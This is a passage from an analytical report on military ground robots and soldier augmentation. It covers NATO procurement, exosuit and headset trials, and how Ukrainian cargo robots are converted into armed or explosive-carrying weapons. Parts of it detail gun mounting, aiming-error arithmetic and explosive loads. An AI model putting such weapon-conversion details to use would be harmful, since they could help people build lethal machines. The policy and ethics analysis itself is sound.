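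NATO's two strategic commands then turn the centre's findings into recommendations and tasks, and two training centres build them into exercises, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Closing the Adaptation Loop* (2026).

For medical evacuation, progress has stalled at the trial. In December 2025 JATEC helped to run a competition for ways to evacuate casualties under heavy drone attack. Vyshnivskyi said two months later that nobody had solved the main problem, which is protecting people, robots and vehicles from drones. The competition did produce three promising medical devices:

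- a backpack-sized artificial kidney;
- a small pump that gives a wounded soldier measured doses of medicine;
- a monitor that sends the casualty's vital signs to medics.

None was in use by February 2026. The organisers were still asking manufacturers for samples, and the kidney needed to meet the Ukrainian health ministry's standards.

JATEC's work on weapons moved faster. By the same date it had passed two finished products to Ukraine, an interceptor drone called Titan and an AI guidance system from Alta Ares. Ukrainian manufacturers had fitted the guidance system to two interceptors, which had already engaged Russian drones. Urgency explains some of the difference, since both NATO and Ukraine had made drone defence their main priority for innovation. Safety also explains some of it, because a faulty pump can kill the patient, which is a more direct harm than an interceptor missing its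 target.

The delay in adopting cargo robots comes after the trials. NATO's defence planning process gives each member targets for what its forces must be able to do, but a member can often meet a logistics target with trucks and drivers. A defence ministry still has to write a requirement for robots and find the money, which can take a long time, as it has in Britain.

### What four members have bought

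The table lists orders for trials and for regular use. It is not a complete inventory.

| Buyer | Robot | Date | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | HORIBA MIRA Viking | About 2020 | 3 | Supply trials |
| Estonia and the Netherlands | Milrem THeMIS | 2020 | 7 | Carrying loads; experiments |
| Germany, for Ukraine | Milrem THeMIS | 2022 | 14 | Evacuation and route clearance |
| Britain | XRC RHINO | February 2026 | – | Experiments in surveillance, supply and evacuation |
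| Britain | ARX Gereon | April 2026 | – | Surveillance |
| Britain | DCE X Series | June 2026 | 15 | Various, including supply |

Britain began with supply robots. It evaluated its Autonomous Last Mile Resupply project in 2019–20, and a follow-on supply programme was due to run until 2023, according to Rovery's *Future of Unmanned Ground Systems* (2020). The Viking robots could each carry up to 750 kilograms, according to Army Technology. In a separate experiment, the army ordered four Mission Master robots for surveillance, according to Defence Connect's *Rheinmetall lands UK Robotic Platoon Vehicles contract*.

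The orders became more frequent in 2026. XRC Robotics says its contract was the first time the ministry had fast-tracked a robot into front-line experiments (UK Defence Journal, *Army awards first fast tracked UGV contract to UK startup*). The order for 15 carriers followed in June. Their manufacturer, Digital Concepts Engineering (DCE), calls it the ministry's largest purchase of ground robots so far (Defense Magazine, *Swarming the Battlefield*). UK Defence Journal's *British Army picks DCE for first operational UGV fleet* describes the order as a move into operational service. It came about six years after the first supply trials.

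Fifteen robots are very few by Ukrainian standards. If each survived three or four missions, as robots on active parts of the Ukrainian front usually do, the fleet would complete about 50 missions. In November, Ukraine's robots completed that many in a little over an hour.

The British Army, by contrast, bought ARX's Gereon robot for "Recce-Strike" experiments, which link reconnaissance to attacks, according to Smith and Lunden (2026), in *ARX Robotics secures British Army contract*. Forces News adds that the robots came with surveillance equipment, although the same model can carry supplies or casualties. In November ARX said it had connected a ground robot to ASGARD, the British Army's targeting network, during an exercise in Kenya, according to Singsit (2026), in *ARX Robotics links UGV to British Army’s ASGARD targeting network*. This is weak evidence that support technology moves into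 targeting, because the British order was for reconnaissance from the start.

The Estonian company Milrem Robotics makes the THeMIS, a ground robot. Estonian soldiers took one to Mali in 2019 to carry supplies on patrols. White (2019) reports that French, German and British officers were evaluating ground robots that year, including the THeMIS. In an announcement carried by Soldier Systems, the company now says that 12 countries have acquired it, but that figure doesn't distinguish countries that have a couple of the robots for trials from those that operate a fleet.

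The Netherlands is the clearest case of an army arming a robot it had first used as a carrier. In 2022 its troops began experimenting with four THeMIS robots armed with machine guns. The manufacturer was already working on armed versions by 2020, when Rovery's slides listed a live firing of a Javelin anti-tank missile and a plan with Thailand for a version with a 30-millimetre gun.

Germany has spent much longer on trials. The Bundeswehr, its armed forces, set up the European Land Robot Trial at NATO's suggestion and first held it in 2006. Diehl Defence won the load-carrying "Mule" event for the second year running in June 2026, according to Shephard Media's *Uncrewed ground vehicles put to the test as NATO eyes autonomous shift* (2026). Winning doesn't bring an order, and the 14 THeMIS robots that Germany bought went to Ukraine, which had an immediate use for them.

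Costs are harder to compare than roles. The Gereon order combines vehicles with surveillance equipment, so even its total price would not give the cost of a plain carrier. Robitaille puts Britain's "Human-Machine Teaming" project at £300 million and recommends it as a model for European investment in support, but doesn't say how much of the money is for support.

### European money for ground robots

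The European Defence Fund pays for research and development, so an army that wants the result has to buy it with its own money. The fund's predecessor paid for iMUGS, a ground-robot project that Milrem led, with the THeMIS as the test vehicle. A later project, COMMANDS, studies convoys that mix crewed and uncrewed vehicles.

The fund's rules exclude lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without meaningful human control over the choice of target and the decision to strike. This limit is close to the one in the Geneva talks. A cargo robot qualifies for funding, and so can a robot with a remotely fired gun.

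Robitaille also faults European spending because the European Union has put much of its effort into military mobility (moving troops and equipment across borders) and neglected the supply networks that keep them fighting. Better bridges and faster border permits help a convoy reach Lithuania, but soldiers in a trench still need someone to deliver their water.

### What peacetime changes

A Ukrainian unit can send a new robot to the front as soon as it works well enough to be worth the risk. Armies at peace have to protect the public and their own soldiers from accidents, and they have fewer soldiers in immediate danger who need the robot.

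Road rules are one constraint. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. A 2022 amendment lets an automated driving system meet that requirement if it complies with the relevant technical and national rules. These rules matter most for convoys of self-driving trucks, because small infantry robots can travel to a training area on a trailer and drive only on military land.

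Certification can take longer, because a robot approved in one country may need new tests in another, and NATO's plan for recognising other members' certificates is voluntary. In July 2026 the alliance also promised to help young companies through existing approvals, which may speed up their applications without removing any tests. Medical robots face extra checks, and should, because a casualty can't get off if the machine malfunctions.

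Peacetime limits on radio use are a less obvious obstacle. Civilian regulators allocate frequencies, and heavy jamming could disrupt mobile phones or aircraft navigation, so armies can rarely practise in the conditions that cause Ukrainian robots the most trouble. A robot may perform well in a trial largely because nobody was allowed to jam it. Innovation Ranges could help if their hosts permit realistic jamming, which would test autonomous navigation better than another demonstration without interference.

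Robitaille recommends pooling military and commercial data across Europe for support software. This would help countries with too few ships or vehicles to train a good repair-forecasting model on their own data. But repair records show which equipment is out of action, so governments have reason to keep them secret even from allies.

Parliaments pay closer attention to weapons than to supplies. The German government has traditionally needed approval from the Bundestag's budget committee for defence contracts above €25 million. It could buy 124 cargo robots at €200,000 each and stay below that limit. Armed machines attract attention for reasons other than price. In 2018 the committee approved a lease of Israeli Heron TP drones that could carry weapons, but politicians put off the decision to arm them. The committee approved missiles for the drones in April 2022, nearly four years later.

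The Heron TP case shows that a parliament can separate the decision to buy a machine from the decision to arm it, although the Heron TP was a surveillance aircraft and not support equipment that became a weapon. This safeguard works only if arming the machine requires a new vote, and mounting a machine gun from existing stocks may not require one.

### Would Ukraine's results hold elsewhere?

NATO might need robots less than Ukraine does because its air forces are much stronger. They would try to destroy an enemy's drone units, depots and command posts, and if they succeeded, trucks could drive closer to the front. But small drone teams are difficult to find from the air, and Robitaille warns European armies against planning for the air superiority and safe rear areas that Western forces had in earlier wars.

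A robot that does well near Pokrovsk needs new trials in the Baltic region because the terrain is different. Much of the Ukrainian front runs through open farmland, where drones can spot a vehicle from far away. Forests in Estonia or Finland would hide a robot better, but they would also weaken its radio link and satellite positioning, and bogs could stop it.

Ukraine is short of infantry after years of war, so it values any machine that keeps soldiers out of danger. Most European armies have the same reason to use robots, because they are small and would feel heavy losses quickly. But they would need operators, mechanics and drone escorts before a war starts, and those posts are hard to justify in peacetime, when robots save few lives. Bidochko doubts that the labour saving is the part of Ukraine's experience that transfers most easily. She reports that officers in Ukraine's Third Army Corps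 said robots also cut paperwork and let junior officers decide how to carry out an order. An army that buys the same robots but keeps its old chain of approvals could miss that benefit.

The choice of tasks probably transfers better than the results. Böhm and colleagues found that ground robots currently suit supply, evacuation, engineering and reconnaissance best. They consider direct combat promising but limited by factors including jamming, endurance and the operator's workload. *Uncrewed Ground Systems*, an earlier paper from the British defence institute RUSI, warned that planners paid too little attention to how robots would reach the battlefield and work with soldiers there.

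NATO should not base its planning on Ukraine's claim that robots handle 80 or 90 percent of some units' supplies. An exercise would provide a better basis, with matched units receiving the same supplies by truck, on foot and by robot under simulated drone attack and real jamming. The organisers would count deliveries, losses and the people each method needed, and repeat the exercise in a Baltic forest and on open ground.

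## Equipment that extends the soldier

A robot can bring ammunition close to a gun, but soldiers still have to lift the shells. Soldier augmentation means equipment or treatment that extends what a soldier can carry, see, know or endure. Much of it contains no AI. AI is most useful in headsets, which are also the equipment most closely connected to weapons.

### Strength

Exosuits are soft garments, and exoskeletons have rigid frames. Unpowered versions store energy in springs or elastic bands, while powered versions have motors and a battery.

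The best-documented American design is SABER, an unpowered exosuit that weighs 1.2 kilograms and contains no AI. Elastic bands run down the back from a harness to sleeves around the thighs. The soldier pulls a switch on the left shoulder to lock a clutch. The bands then stretch as the soldier bends and help pull the body back upright. Pinching the switch releases the clutch, so the soldier can run or climb freely.

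The strain that a load puts on the lower back depends on its weight and its distance from the body:

moment = mass × 9.81 × horizontal distance to the hip

A 45-kilogram artillery shell held 60 centimetres from the hip produces about 265 newton-metres of torque. Most commercial back-support suits supply no more than 50 newton-metres, so the wearer's back must still counter at least four-fifths of the torque from the shell.

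Even this much help can let soldiers lift more. In *Can back exosuits simultaneously increase lifting endurance and reduce musculoskeletal disorder risk?* (2024), Rodzak, Slaughter and colleagues had American artillery soldiers lift ammunition every six seconds until they couldn't keep up. Four soldiers lifted 45-kilogram shells, first without the SABER exosuit and then with it. Three managed 62 to 75 percent more lifts in the suit, but the fourth managed 37 percent fewer. Another four lifted 55-kilogram boxes without the suit, with it, and then without it again. All four managed the most lifts in the suit, 28 to 38 percent more than the average of their other two attempts.

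A suit that lets soldiers lift more could still wear out their backs. If they do 50 percent more lifts, each lift has to cause at least a third less damage to leave them no worse off. Rodzak and colleagues estimated that total back damage fell by 27 to 93 percent. In their model, damage rises much faster than load, so a little help at the hardest point of a lift prevents a lot of damage. The estimate comes from a calculation based partly on tests of cadaver tissue, not from a count of injuries.

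Soldiers also liked the suit in the field. In *Evaluation of U.S. Army Soldiers wearing a back exosuit*, Slaughter, Rodzak and colleagues (2023) had 11 soldiers wear it for two to four hours of a live-fire exercise. Nine of the ten who gave an opinion said it improved their ability to do their job, and all 11 said they would probably wear a finished version. The exercise had no comparison group, and the team that ran both studies had also designed the suit.

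The US Army diagnosed an average of 460 back overuse injuries a day between 2016 and 2019, so even a small reduction would be valuable. For now, there is better evidence for exercise. In a randomised trial of 433 male recruits, *The Effectiveness of a Functional Preconditioning Program in Reducing Musculoskeletal Injuries* found that 15.3 percent of those who followed a preparatory programme reported an injury during basic training, compared with 52.3 percent of the others.

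Results for powered devices are mixed. Sefton, Neal and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of a commercial lower extremity exoskeleton on metabolic load*, tested a motorised ankle exoskeleton, the ExoBoot, on nine volunteers. Each walked uphill on a treadmill with a pack weighing 30 percent of their body weight, once with the device and once without, in random order. They used about 10 percent less energy per minute with it but didn't last longer. Their times averaged 24 minutes with the exoskeleton and just over 25 without. Two people tripped because of it, and one who had completed the full 40 minutes without it stopped after 22 minutes with foot pain. Poorly fitting boots may explain some of this.

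The ExoBoot also lengthened the strides of men carrying 22.7 kilograms over 5 kilometres. The editorial *Exoskeleton gait training* counts the longer strides as a benefit, but that is debatable, because shorter strides reduce the load on the bones, according to *Effects of an active ankle exoskeleton on the walking biomechanics*. Longer strides might therefore raise a soldier's risk of stress fractures, even if they help the soldier cover ground more easily.

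Ukrainian gunners were testing a powered leg exoskeleton near Pokrovsk in March 2026. Crews in the 147th Artillery Brigade carry 15 to 30 shells a day, each weighing about 50 kilograms. Their corps says the device reduces the load on leg muscles by up to 30 percent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Gunners can carry a small car’s weight in shells every day*. A senior artillery officer said the crews tire less and work faster. But in its announcement, the corps didn't say how many soldiers took part, how it measured fatigue or whether the device prevented any injuries.

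The device is a consumer product from Hypershell, whose cheapest model costs $800, according to Popular Science's *Ukraine’s military brings exoskeletons to the front line*. Its software adjusts the motors to the wearer's gait, so it contains a little AI. Hypershell told the magazine that it doesn't sell to armies or condone military use, but it has little control over what buyers do. Several Ukrainian units are also testing the Gyurza-1, a mechanical frame with no electronics to charge or repair, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new exoskeleton has no electronics, no power supply*.

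Many of these trials involve artillery because crews handle a lot of heavy shells. An exosuit that helps a crew keep firing adds to an army's firepower, as does a robot that brings ammunition.

### Perception

The US Army's headset programme, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), has been a far more expensive attempt at augmentation. According to UploadVR's *The US Army Will Test Hundreds Of Anduril & Rivet AR Headsets*, it began as a customised version of Microsoft's HoloLens, which overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view. The Army wanted to add night vision, maps and the positions of other troops. Its 2021 agreement with Microsoft allowed for about 120,000 headsets and up to $22 billion over ten years, or roughly $180,000 per headset including support.

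Soldiers who tested IVAS complained about its weight and shape and said it made them nauseous, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). Nausea is a common problem with such displays because the eyes and inner ear sense different movements if the picture lags even slightly behind the wearer's head. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could waste the whole $22 billion on a system soldiers might not want to use.

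The weapons company Anduril took over from Microsoft in 2025. Soon after, the Army moved to a new programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command. That September Anduril announced a $159 million prototype contract and the start-up Rivet announced one for $195 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). Elbit Systems of America is also working on the programme.

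Anduril's first version consists of glasses, a small computer, a battery, a controller and a bar of night-vision and thermal sensors that folds down over the glasses after dark. The display weighs about 110 grams. The company cut some functions from 21 button presses to two, and the wearer can quickly clear the display to see the surroundings unaided. But Quay Barnett, the executive in charge, said this design was not right for night use. The next version will show a digital night-vision picture closer to the eye, with a field of view about 70 percent wider than that of current goggles.

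Army Rangers tried the first version in the summer of 2026. In August Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to publish the Rangers' comments, so the favourable account of the redesign comes from Anduril itself. The company plans to deliver 170 headsets of the next version, with testing due to start in early 2027. Barnett said the Army could choose a design for production in fiscal 2028, about a decade after Microsoft began work on IVAS.

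### Knowledge

*Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Rivet makes smart glasses instead of a full headset and had delivered 70 prototypes by October. Rivet first wanted to give infantry information for targeting and navigation, and later extended the glasses to technical and mechanical work. The product therefore moved from combat towards support, the opposite of what critics fear.

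For a mechanic, a wearable assistant could work much like an office chatbot connected to a set of documents. A camera and microphone record the faulty part and the mechanic's question, a model finds the relevant page of the manual, and a display shows the next step, leaving the mechanic's hands free. Barnett thinks the most advanced AI models, worn by a soldier, could do much more than the Army originally asked for. Anduril is paying for some of this research itself, including work on voice control. These assistants are still prototypes.

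### Health and endurance

Health monitors are further along. A sensor on the body measures signs such as heart rate, breathing and temperature, and software warns a medic when they suggest shock or heatstroke. A fixed threshold is enough for a simple alarm, but AI could help rank several casualties by urgency. In Poland in 2026, the US Army tested trauma sensors from several companies, and it will use the results to decide which should move towards a regular Army programme, according to its *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army’s Innovation Engine*.

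Commanders could use the same readings before a battle to decide who is rested enough to join an assault. This resembles using repair forecasts to choose which bombers will fly, except that the data are medical.

Drugs are the oldest form of augmentation and involve no AI. The US Air Force has allowed pilots to take stimulants on long missions for decades. In 2002 an American pilot killed four Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan when he bombed a training exercise by mistake. Defence lawyers argued that the amphetamines he had taken could have impaired his judgement. Investigators blamed the pilots' conduct, but the case raised the question of how freely pilots can refuse stimulants if refusing may keep them from flying.

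### From a map to a trigger

A headset used for support can become a targeting device without looking any different. The table shows a soldier on a night patrol whose equipment gains one function at a time.

| What the equipment does | Function |
|---|---|
| Shows a map and the route to a supply point | Navigation |
| Shows the positions of friendly troops | Command and control |
| Outlines a warm shape and labels it a person | Detection |
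| Labels the person as hostile | Target identification |
| Sends the person's position to a drone team, or displays the rifle's aim point | Preparation to fire |
| Calculates the aim, or delays the shot until the rifle lines up | Fire control |
| Leaves the soldier to pull the trigger | Decision to fire |

The headset's map is a support tool. Detecting people could count as either support or targeting, because it can help the soldier find a wounded comrade as easily as an enemy. Once the software labels someone as hostile, it is doing part of the targeting, even if the headset is not connected to a weapon.

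The US Army's ENVG-B night-vision goggles can already show the picture from a rifle's thermal sight, which lets a soldier aim around a corner without AI. Their manufacturer, L3Harris, planned to combine them with Anduril's Lattice software in a prototype headset for a 2026 exercise, according to Munoz in *Special Report*. Lattice links sensors and combines their data. Janes reports that it will also manage automated fire control in an Army system for shooting down drones. Lattice is older than both projects, so its use in both isn't evidence that technology moved from support to weapons.

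Some rifle sights also control when the rifle fires. With the Israeli SMASH sight, the soldier selects a target and holds down the trigger, and the software releases the shot when it predicts a hit. The British Army ordered 225 of these sights in 2023, mainly for use against small drones.

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon still exclude such a sight, because the soldier chooses the target and can cancel the shot by releasing the trigger. They also exclude a headset that labels people as hostile, as long as a soldier decides whether to shoot.

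That is a sensible way to classify machines, but it does little to ensure that a person exercises judgement. A soldier who fires at whatever the display marks has made the final decision in law, although the software has largely chosen the target. In a firefight, the soldier may have even less time to check the label than the ten seconds an air defence operator may get. Humanitarian law still requires the soldier to distinguish fighters from civilians, and a wrong label makes that harder.

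Whether the soldier pulls the trigger also matters less if the soldier directs other machines. Terrill reports that Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, envisions a soldier commanding an AI agent that commands robots and drones. If the agent chose targets and the drones attacked them without another human decision, the system would be an autonomous weapon, and the glasses might need only a software update to work as part of it.

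### Consent and the ethics of augmentation

The weapons review required by Article 36 would probably cover a headset linked to a rifle sight, but not a map display or an exosuit. Medical ethics and the ordinary duty to protect soldiers' health apply more widely, because augmentation can harm the person who uses it.

NATO's strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement, published in April 2024, has six principles: lawfulness, responsibility, safety, human agency, informed consent and sustainability. Human agency means that an enhancement must not take away a person's judgement or freedom of conscience. The strategy treats reversibility, invasiveness and whether a change can be inherited as important considerations, but not strict limits. It suggests that medical, legal and policy officials could review a technology before anyone uses it. NATO's separate AI principles also apply if the equipment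 contains AI.

The strategy's consent principle allows personnel to use these technologies only with "explicit and informed consent". Because the strategy's definition of enhancement also includes exoskeletons and devices that improve awareness, a literal reading could let a soldier refuse a headset that the rest of the squad depends on. Armies normally order soldiers to wear their equipment. A workable rule would require much stronger consent for an implant or a drug than for glasses a soldier can take off.

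Genuine consent is difficult to get in a hierarchy. Slaughter and colleagues kept commanding officers away while they recruited volunteers and collected their answers, so that nobody would feel pressured to take part. A unit in combat can't keep commanders out of the decision, because whoever offers the equipment usually also gives the orders.

France's defence ethics committee set firmer limits in its December 2020 opinion on the augmented soldier. It accepted research into augmentation, partly so that France would not fall behind its adversaries, but ruled out genetic modification and changes that would undermine a soldier's free will or make it hard to return to civilian life. The defence minister, Florence Parly, summed up the policy as yes to Iron Man's armour and no to Spider-Man's mutation. Exoskeletons are easy to accept by that standard, but a brain implant would need much closer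 examination.

The British defence ministry's think tank took a more permissive view in *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, a 2021 study written with German military planners. It argued that defence couldn't wait for others to settle the ethics and that there may even be a moral obligation to augment people when this protects them. The argument has some force, since refusing a soldier a suit that prevents injuries also does harm. But it depends on evidence of benefit, which is still thin for exosuits and headsets. It also does little to settle who decides when the army benefits and the soldier bears the risk.

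### What armies have bought

| Equipment | AI | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpowered exosuits | None | 470 ordered by Australia; trials elsewhere |
| Powered exoskeletons | Some, to adapt to the wearer | Trials |
| US Army headsets and smart glasses | Yes | Prototypes, with contracts worth $354 million |
| Wearable assistants | Yes | Prototypes |
| Trauma sensors | Varies | US Army choosing suppliers |
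| Stimulants | None | In use |

The Australian air force ordered 470 exosuits, the largest single military order by number, according to Exoskeleton Report's *Royal Australian Air Force Orders 470 Exosuits*. The suits help staff who load baggage and cargo onto aircraft. They are HeroWear's Apex 2 model, from the civilian line on which the Vanderbilt University team based SABER.

American purchases have been smaller. The Army was already drafting requirements for an exoskeleton in 2020 (Breaking Defense, 2020), but four years later it told the newsletter Laser Wars that it hadn't determined what a military exoskeleton was primarily for. US Special Operations Command had earlier spent more than five years on a more ambitious project, an armoured "Iron Man suit". It confirmed in 2019 that it wouldn't field the suit, because too many complex parts depended on one another. Simpler devices may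 do better. Edgerun, which makes a motorised hip exoskeleton, said in December 2026 that it was close to sales to Ukraine and the United States (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Exoskeleton maker Edgerun close to sales to Ukraine and US, CEO says*).

Augmentation therefore brings little AI into armed forces. The equipment that soldiers already use mostly has no AI, and the equipment with the most AI is still in testing. Even the headset contracts are small compared with the Army's other software spending. In October 2026 Anduril won a contract to extend the Army's command network worth up to $1.8 billion, about five times the value of the headset contracts, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026).

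A successful headset could change this quickly, since the Army once planned to buy 120,000 of them. But most of that spending would be hard to count as support, because the headset is designed around infantry combat. The Army wants it for night vision and for command and control of drones, and showing repair manuals to mechanics would be an extra use.

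## How a cargo vehicle becomes a weapon

Arming a ground robot is easier to trace than turning a headset into a targeting device, because the robot needs a gun, a mount and motors, or at least a load of explosives, while the headset may need only a software update. The table lists the parts of a remotely driven robot with a machine gun and shows which of them have already been tested on a cargo robot.

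| Part | What it does | Has supply work tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis | Carries the load over rough ground | Yes, but not against recoil |
| Power | Runs the motors and electronics | Yes for driving, less so for long waits |
| Communications | Carries video and commands | Yes |
| Localisation | Works out where the robot is | Well enough for driving, not always for aiming |
| Route planning | Finds a passable way there and back | Yes, though people do most of it |
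| Obstacle avoidance | Keeps the robot out of holes and mud | Partly; most robots rely on the driver |
| Operator station | Shows the video and takes commands | Yes, but it needs controls for the gun |
| Target detection | Finds a person or vehicle | No |
| Tracking | Keeps the sight on a moving target | No |
| Aiming | Points the barrel and corrects for distance and wind | No |
| Firing controls | Pull the trigger on command | No |
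| Safety locks | Prevent an unintended shot | No |

The first seven parts make up most of the machine, and mud, jamming and drones make them hard to get right. But a robot that lays or clears mines tests them just as well as a supply robot does, so supply work is not the only way to develop them.

### Adding a gun

Arming a cargo vehicle takes modest mechanical work, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026). Engineers attach a machine gun with brackets, add an electric trigger and use motors to turn the turret. The gun needs no modification. They usually choose the American Browning M2 because Ukraine's partners regularly supply ammunition for it.

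Aiming is harder. A compass error of one degree makes little difference to a driver who can see the track, but for a weapon

miss = distance × tan(angular error)

so one degree at 500 metres puts the shot almost 9 metres to one side. An operator who looks through the gun's own camera can correct for this. A grenade launcher that fires over trees at a set of coordinates offers no such view, so its turret relies on four or five sensors, including compasses, gyroscopes and satellite positioning. Moving targets add another error. A vehicle crossing at 10 metres a second travels about 6 metres while a heavy machine-gun bullet covers 500 metres, and the software has to aim ahead of it.

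A robot that carries cargo well can still work poorly as a weapon platform. The recoil of a grenade launcher destabilises light robots, and vibration loosens bolts and damages electronics. If a round jams, someone usually has to go to the robot to clear the jam. Ukrainska Pravda reports that only five of 13 manufacturers passed a live-fire test run by the 3rd Assault Brigade and the Snake Island Institute.

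Some turrets also use AI to detect movement or heat, follow the target and alert the operator, who decides whether to fire. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the brigade's armed robot company under the call sign Makar, described a grenade launcher turret that can engage targets "independently". A soldier marks out a patch of forest, and the turret fires across it in a zigzag. The zigzag suggests automated area fire, in which the turret only follows a preset pattern over ground a person chose. If the turret finds the people itself, it is close to an autonomous weapon.

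Little is public about the safety locks on these robots, but the robots can't simply use the same settings as a supply robot. Tencore's AI KIT can bring a robot back to base when its link fails, which is useful if the robot is carrying water but could endanger its crew if it is carrying live explosives.

Cargo and armed robots can share a chassis. RoverTech's ZMIY, a Ukrainian ground robot, comes in versions for cargo, evacuation, demining, firefighting and combat support, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*. RoverTech says it tested its first logistics robots in combat and changed them at soldiers' request. A version armed with a Browning now uses another company's camera and sensor to find targets and steady the gun.

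The name of Tencore's TerMIT stands for "Terrain Modular Infantry Transporter". *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports the company's statement that it had delivered more than 4,000 robots, some with weapon stations from partner companies. Soldiers have mounted other weapon stations themselves, and Tencore sometimes learns of this from videos. So individual robots may well have changed roles after delivery, though the company says only "a very small number" do combat work.

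### Filling the cargo deck with explosives

A cargo robot can become a weapon without any targeting parts. Its driver steers it to an enemy position and detonates the load.

The 5th Assault Brigade released a video in December 2025 of a logistics robot it had turned into a weapon, according to razomua.media. The following month, Zinkevych's company, NC13, loaded a robot with a dozen anti-tank mines, containing about 90 kilograms of explosive in all, and drove it 19 kilometres into a Russian bunker. Euromaidan Press' *Some Ukrainian bomber drones aren’t carrying bombs anymore. They’re carrying robots* (2026) explains that a unit might prefer a robot to a bomb because the robot can drive in through the door, however much earth and timber the defenders have piled on the roof.

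Russia has done something similar with the Depesha, a multipurpose robot it first showed in 2024. Militarnyi's *Russia Delivers Depesha Ground Drones to Army* (2025) reports that Russian forces had already used it as an explosive robot.

These are the most direct conversions from supply to attack, and they need no AI. The same vehicle can carry mines to engineers one night and into a bunker the next, and the only new part it needs is a detonator. Attacks can even be counted as logistics. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) cites an analyst's estimate of the robots' share of "logistics tasks", which includes everything from evacuating the wounded to carrying explosives into enemy positions.

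### Khartiia's robotic operation, December 2024

The Khartiia brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, now a corps, announced that it had carried out its first fully robotic operation at the beginning of December 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones*. The attack took place near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv.

Accounts differ on how many ground robots with guns took part. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) refers to dozens of ground robots with machine guns. But the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* quotes the brigade's spokesman as saying "dozens of units of robotic and unmanned equipment", which would include aircraft. A staff officer who helped plan the attack mentioned only one ground robot with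 a gun turret, alongside explosive ground robots, attack drones, heavy bombers and reconnaissance aircraft. The smaller number is more likely.

In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault*, the officer's account shows that much of the work was driving. Five to seven people began the planning. They mapped exact routes from detailed aerial images, updated the maps almost daily because rain could change the ground, and rehearsed at a training area. During the attack, the turret fired and an explosive robot reached its target in dense forest, and the blast also cleared the trees that had hidden the position from the air. One ground robot got stuck, and a turret robot bogged down on the way back. The brigade says that Russian fire destroyed none of the machines and that its infantry later secured a new foothold.

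Supply crews need the same skills in mapping, radio and driving through mud. A sergeant who took part said the unit already had experience in supply, evacuation, mine-laying, demining, explosive attacks and fire support. This suggests that the same people did both supply and combat jobs, but it doesn't show that supply came first, since the unit may have learned all of these jobs at about the same time. The unit also designs and builds its own robots, so it didn't depend on a supplier's cargo model.

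Support and combat work still overlap. The commander known as "Mathematician", who heads Khartiia's combined robot unit, told Mezha that a robot had brought back a soldier with a broken foot across four kilometres of shell holes. He also plans attacks with armed robots.

### The robot that held a crossroads for 45 days

In the summer of 2025, one robot, the Droid TW 12.7, replaced an infantry team at a contested crossroads for 45 days. A spokesperson for Ukraine's Third Army Corps told Washington Technology that the robot carried a Browning machine gun and that its operator sat about 10 kilometres away. Aerial drones watched the area, and the operator fired after they reported movement. *Our terminator* (2025), published by the Ukrainian military's news outlet ArmyInform, says Russian troops failed to break through and no Ukrainian soldier died.

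The robot held the crossroads for only part of each day, so the drones overhead were essential. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that it moved forward each day and withdrew to cover each evening. Charter 97 (2026), drawing on an interview with Zinkevych, reports that it also went back every two days to a crew about 4 kilometres from the front for servicing, which took four hours at first and two after the unit bought more batteries. The accounts all come from the corps, the company commander or the manufacturer, none of which is neutral.

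The brigade's supply robots were already delivering 30 tonnes a month in January 2025, when the brigade began building its school for robot crews. The new company, NC13, came later. The corps announced it on 2 September 2025, by which time its robots had already taken part in assaults and captured prisoners, according to UNITED24 Media.

The crews don't seem to have come mainly from supply work, though. In dev.ua's *50% of our unit's fighters are former SZChshnyky*, Zinkevych says his sergeants and officers are former assault troops in their twenties. Half the company were former SZChshnyky, soldiers who had left other units without permission, and most of the rest were young recruits. The former SZChshnyky take a six-week course.

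Zinkevych credits supply work with creating a market. He said many cargo robots were on sale because teams had used them for supply for more than a year and a half, while armed models were scarce because few units had wanted them. His company invited manufacturers to drive robots from a dugout, and many of them improved their machines afterwards. His account is evidence that manufacturers learned on supply robots first, but it also means the armed versions needed separate work.

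He called his unit "partly autonomy haters". They accept AI that helps to aim a gun or watch a sector but don't want it to drive the robot from one place to another. Autonomous navigation is the AI being tested on supply robots, so one of Ukraine's leading armed units rejects the software it could most easily adopt from them. The unit does want AI that detects and tracks people, but supply work is not an obvious source of it.

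### The landing on Kinburn Spit, July 2026

On 13 July 2026 Ukraine's 123rd Territorial Defence Brigade announced that an uncrewed boat had carried an armed robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea coast. The robot rolled ashore and opened fire. The brigade didn't give the date of the mission, according to TWZ's *Ukraine Lands Armed Robot Ashore In Russian-Held Territory Via Drone Boat* (2026).

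Euromaidan Press says the robot had a .50-calibre gun, but dev.ua's *A naval drone and a pair of NRCs dealt with the enemy* reports that DevDroid, which made the weapon module, identifies the module as the Wolly 7.62. The manufacturer is more likely to be right about the calibre. Bidochko adds that the module has an AI-assisted targeting system. It is unclear what the AI did on the beach. It may have picked out a target for the operator or steadied the aim, or it may have done nothing, since the brigade's video shows fire at a stationary installation.

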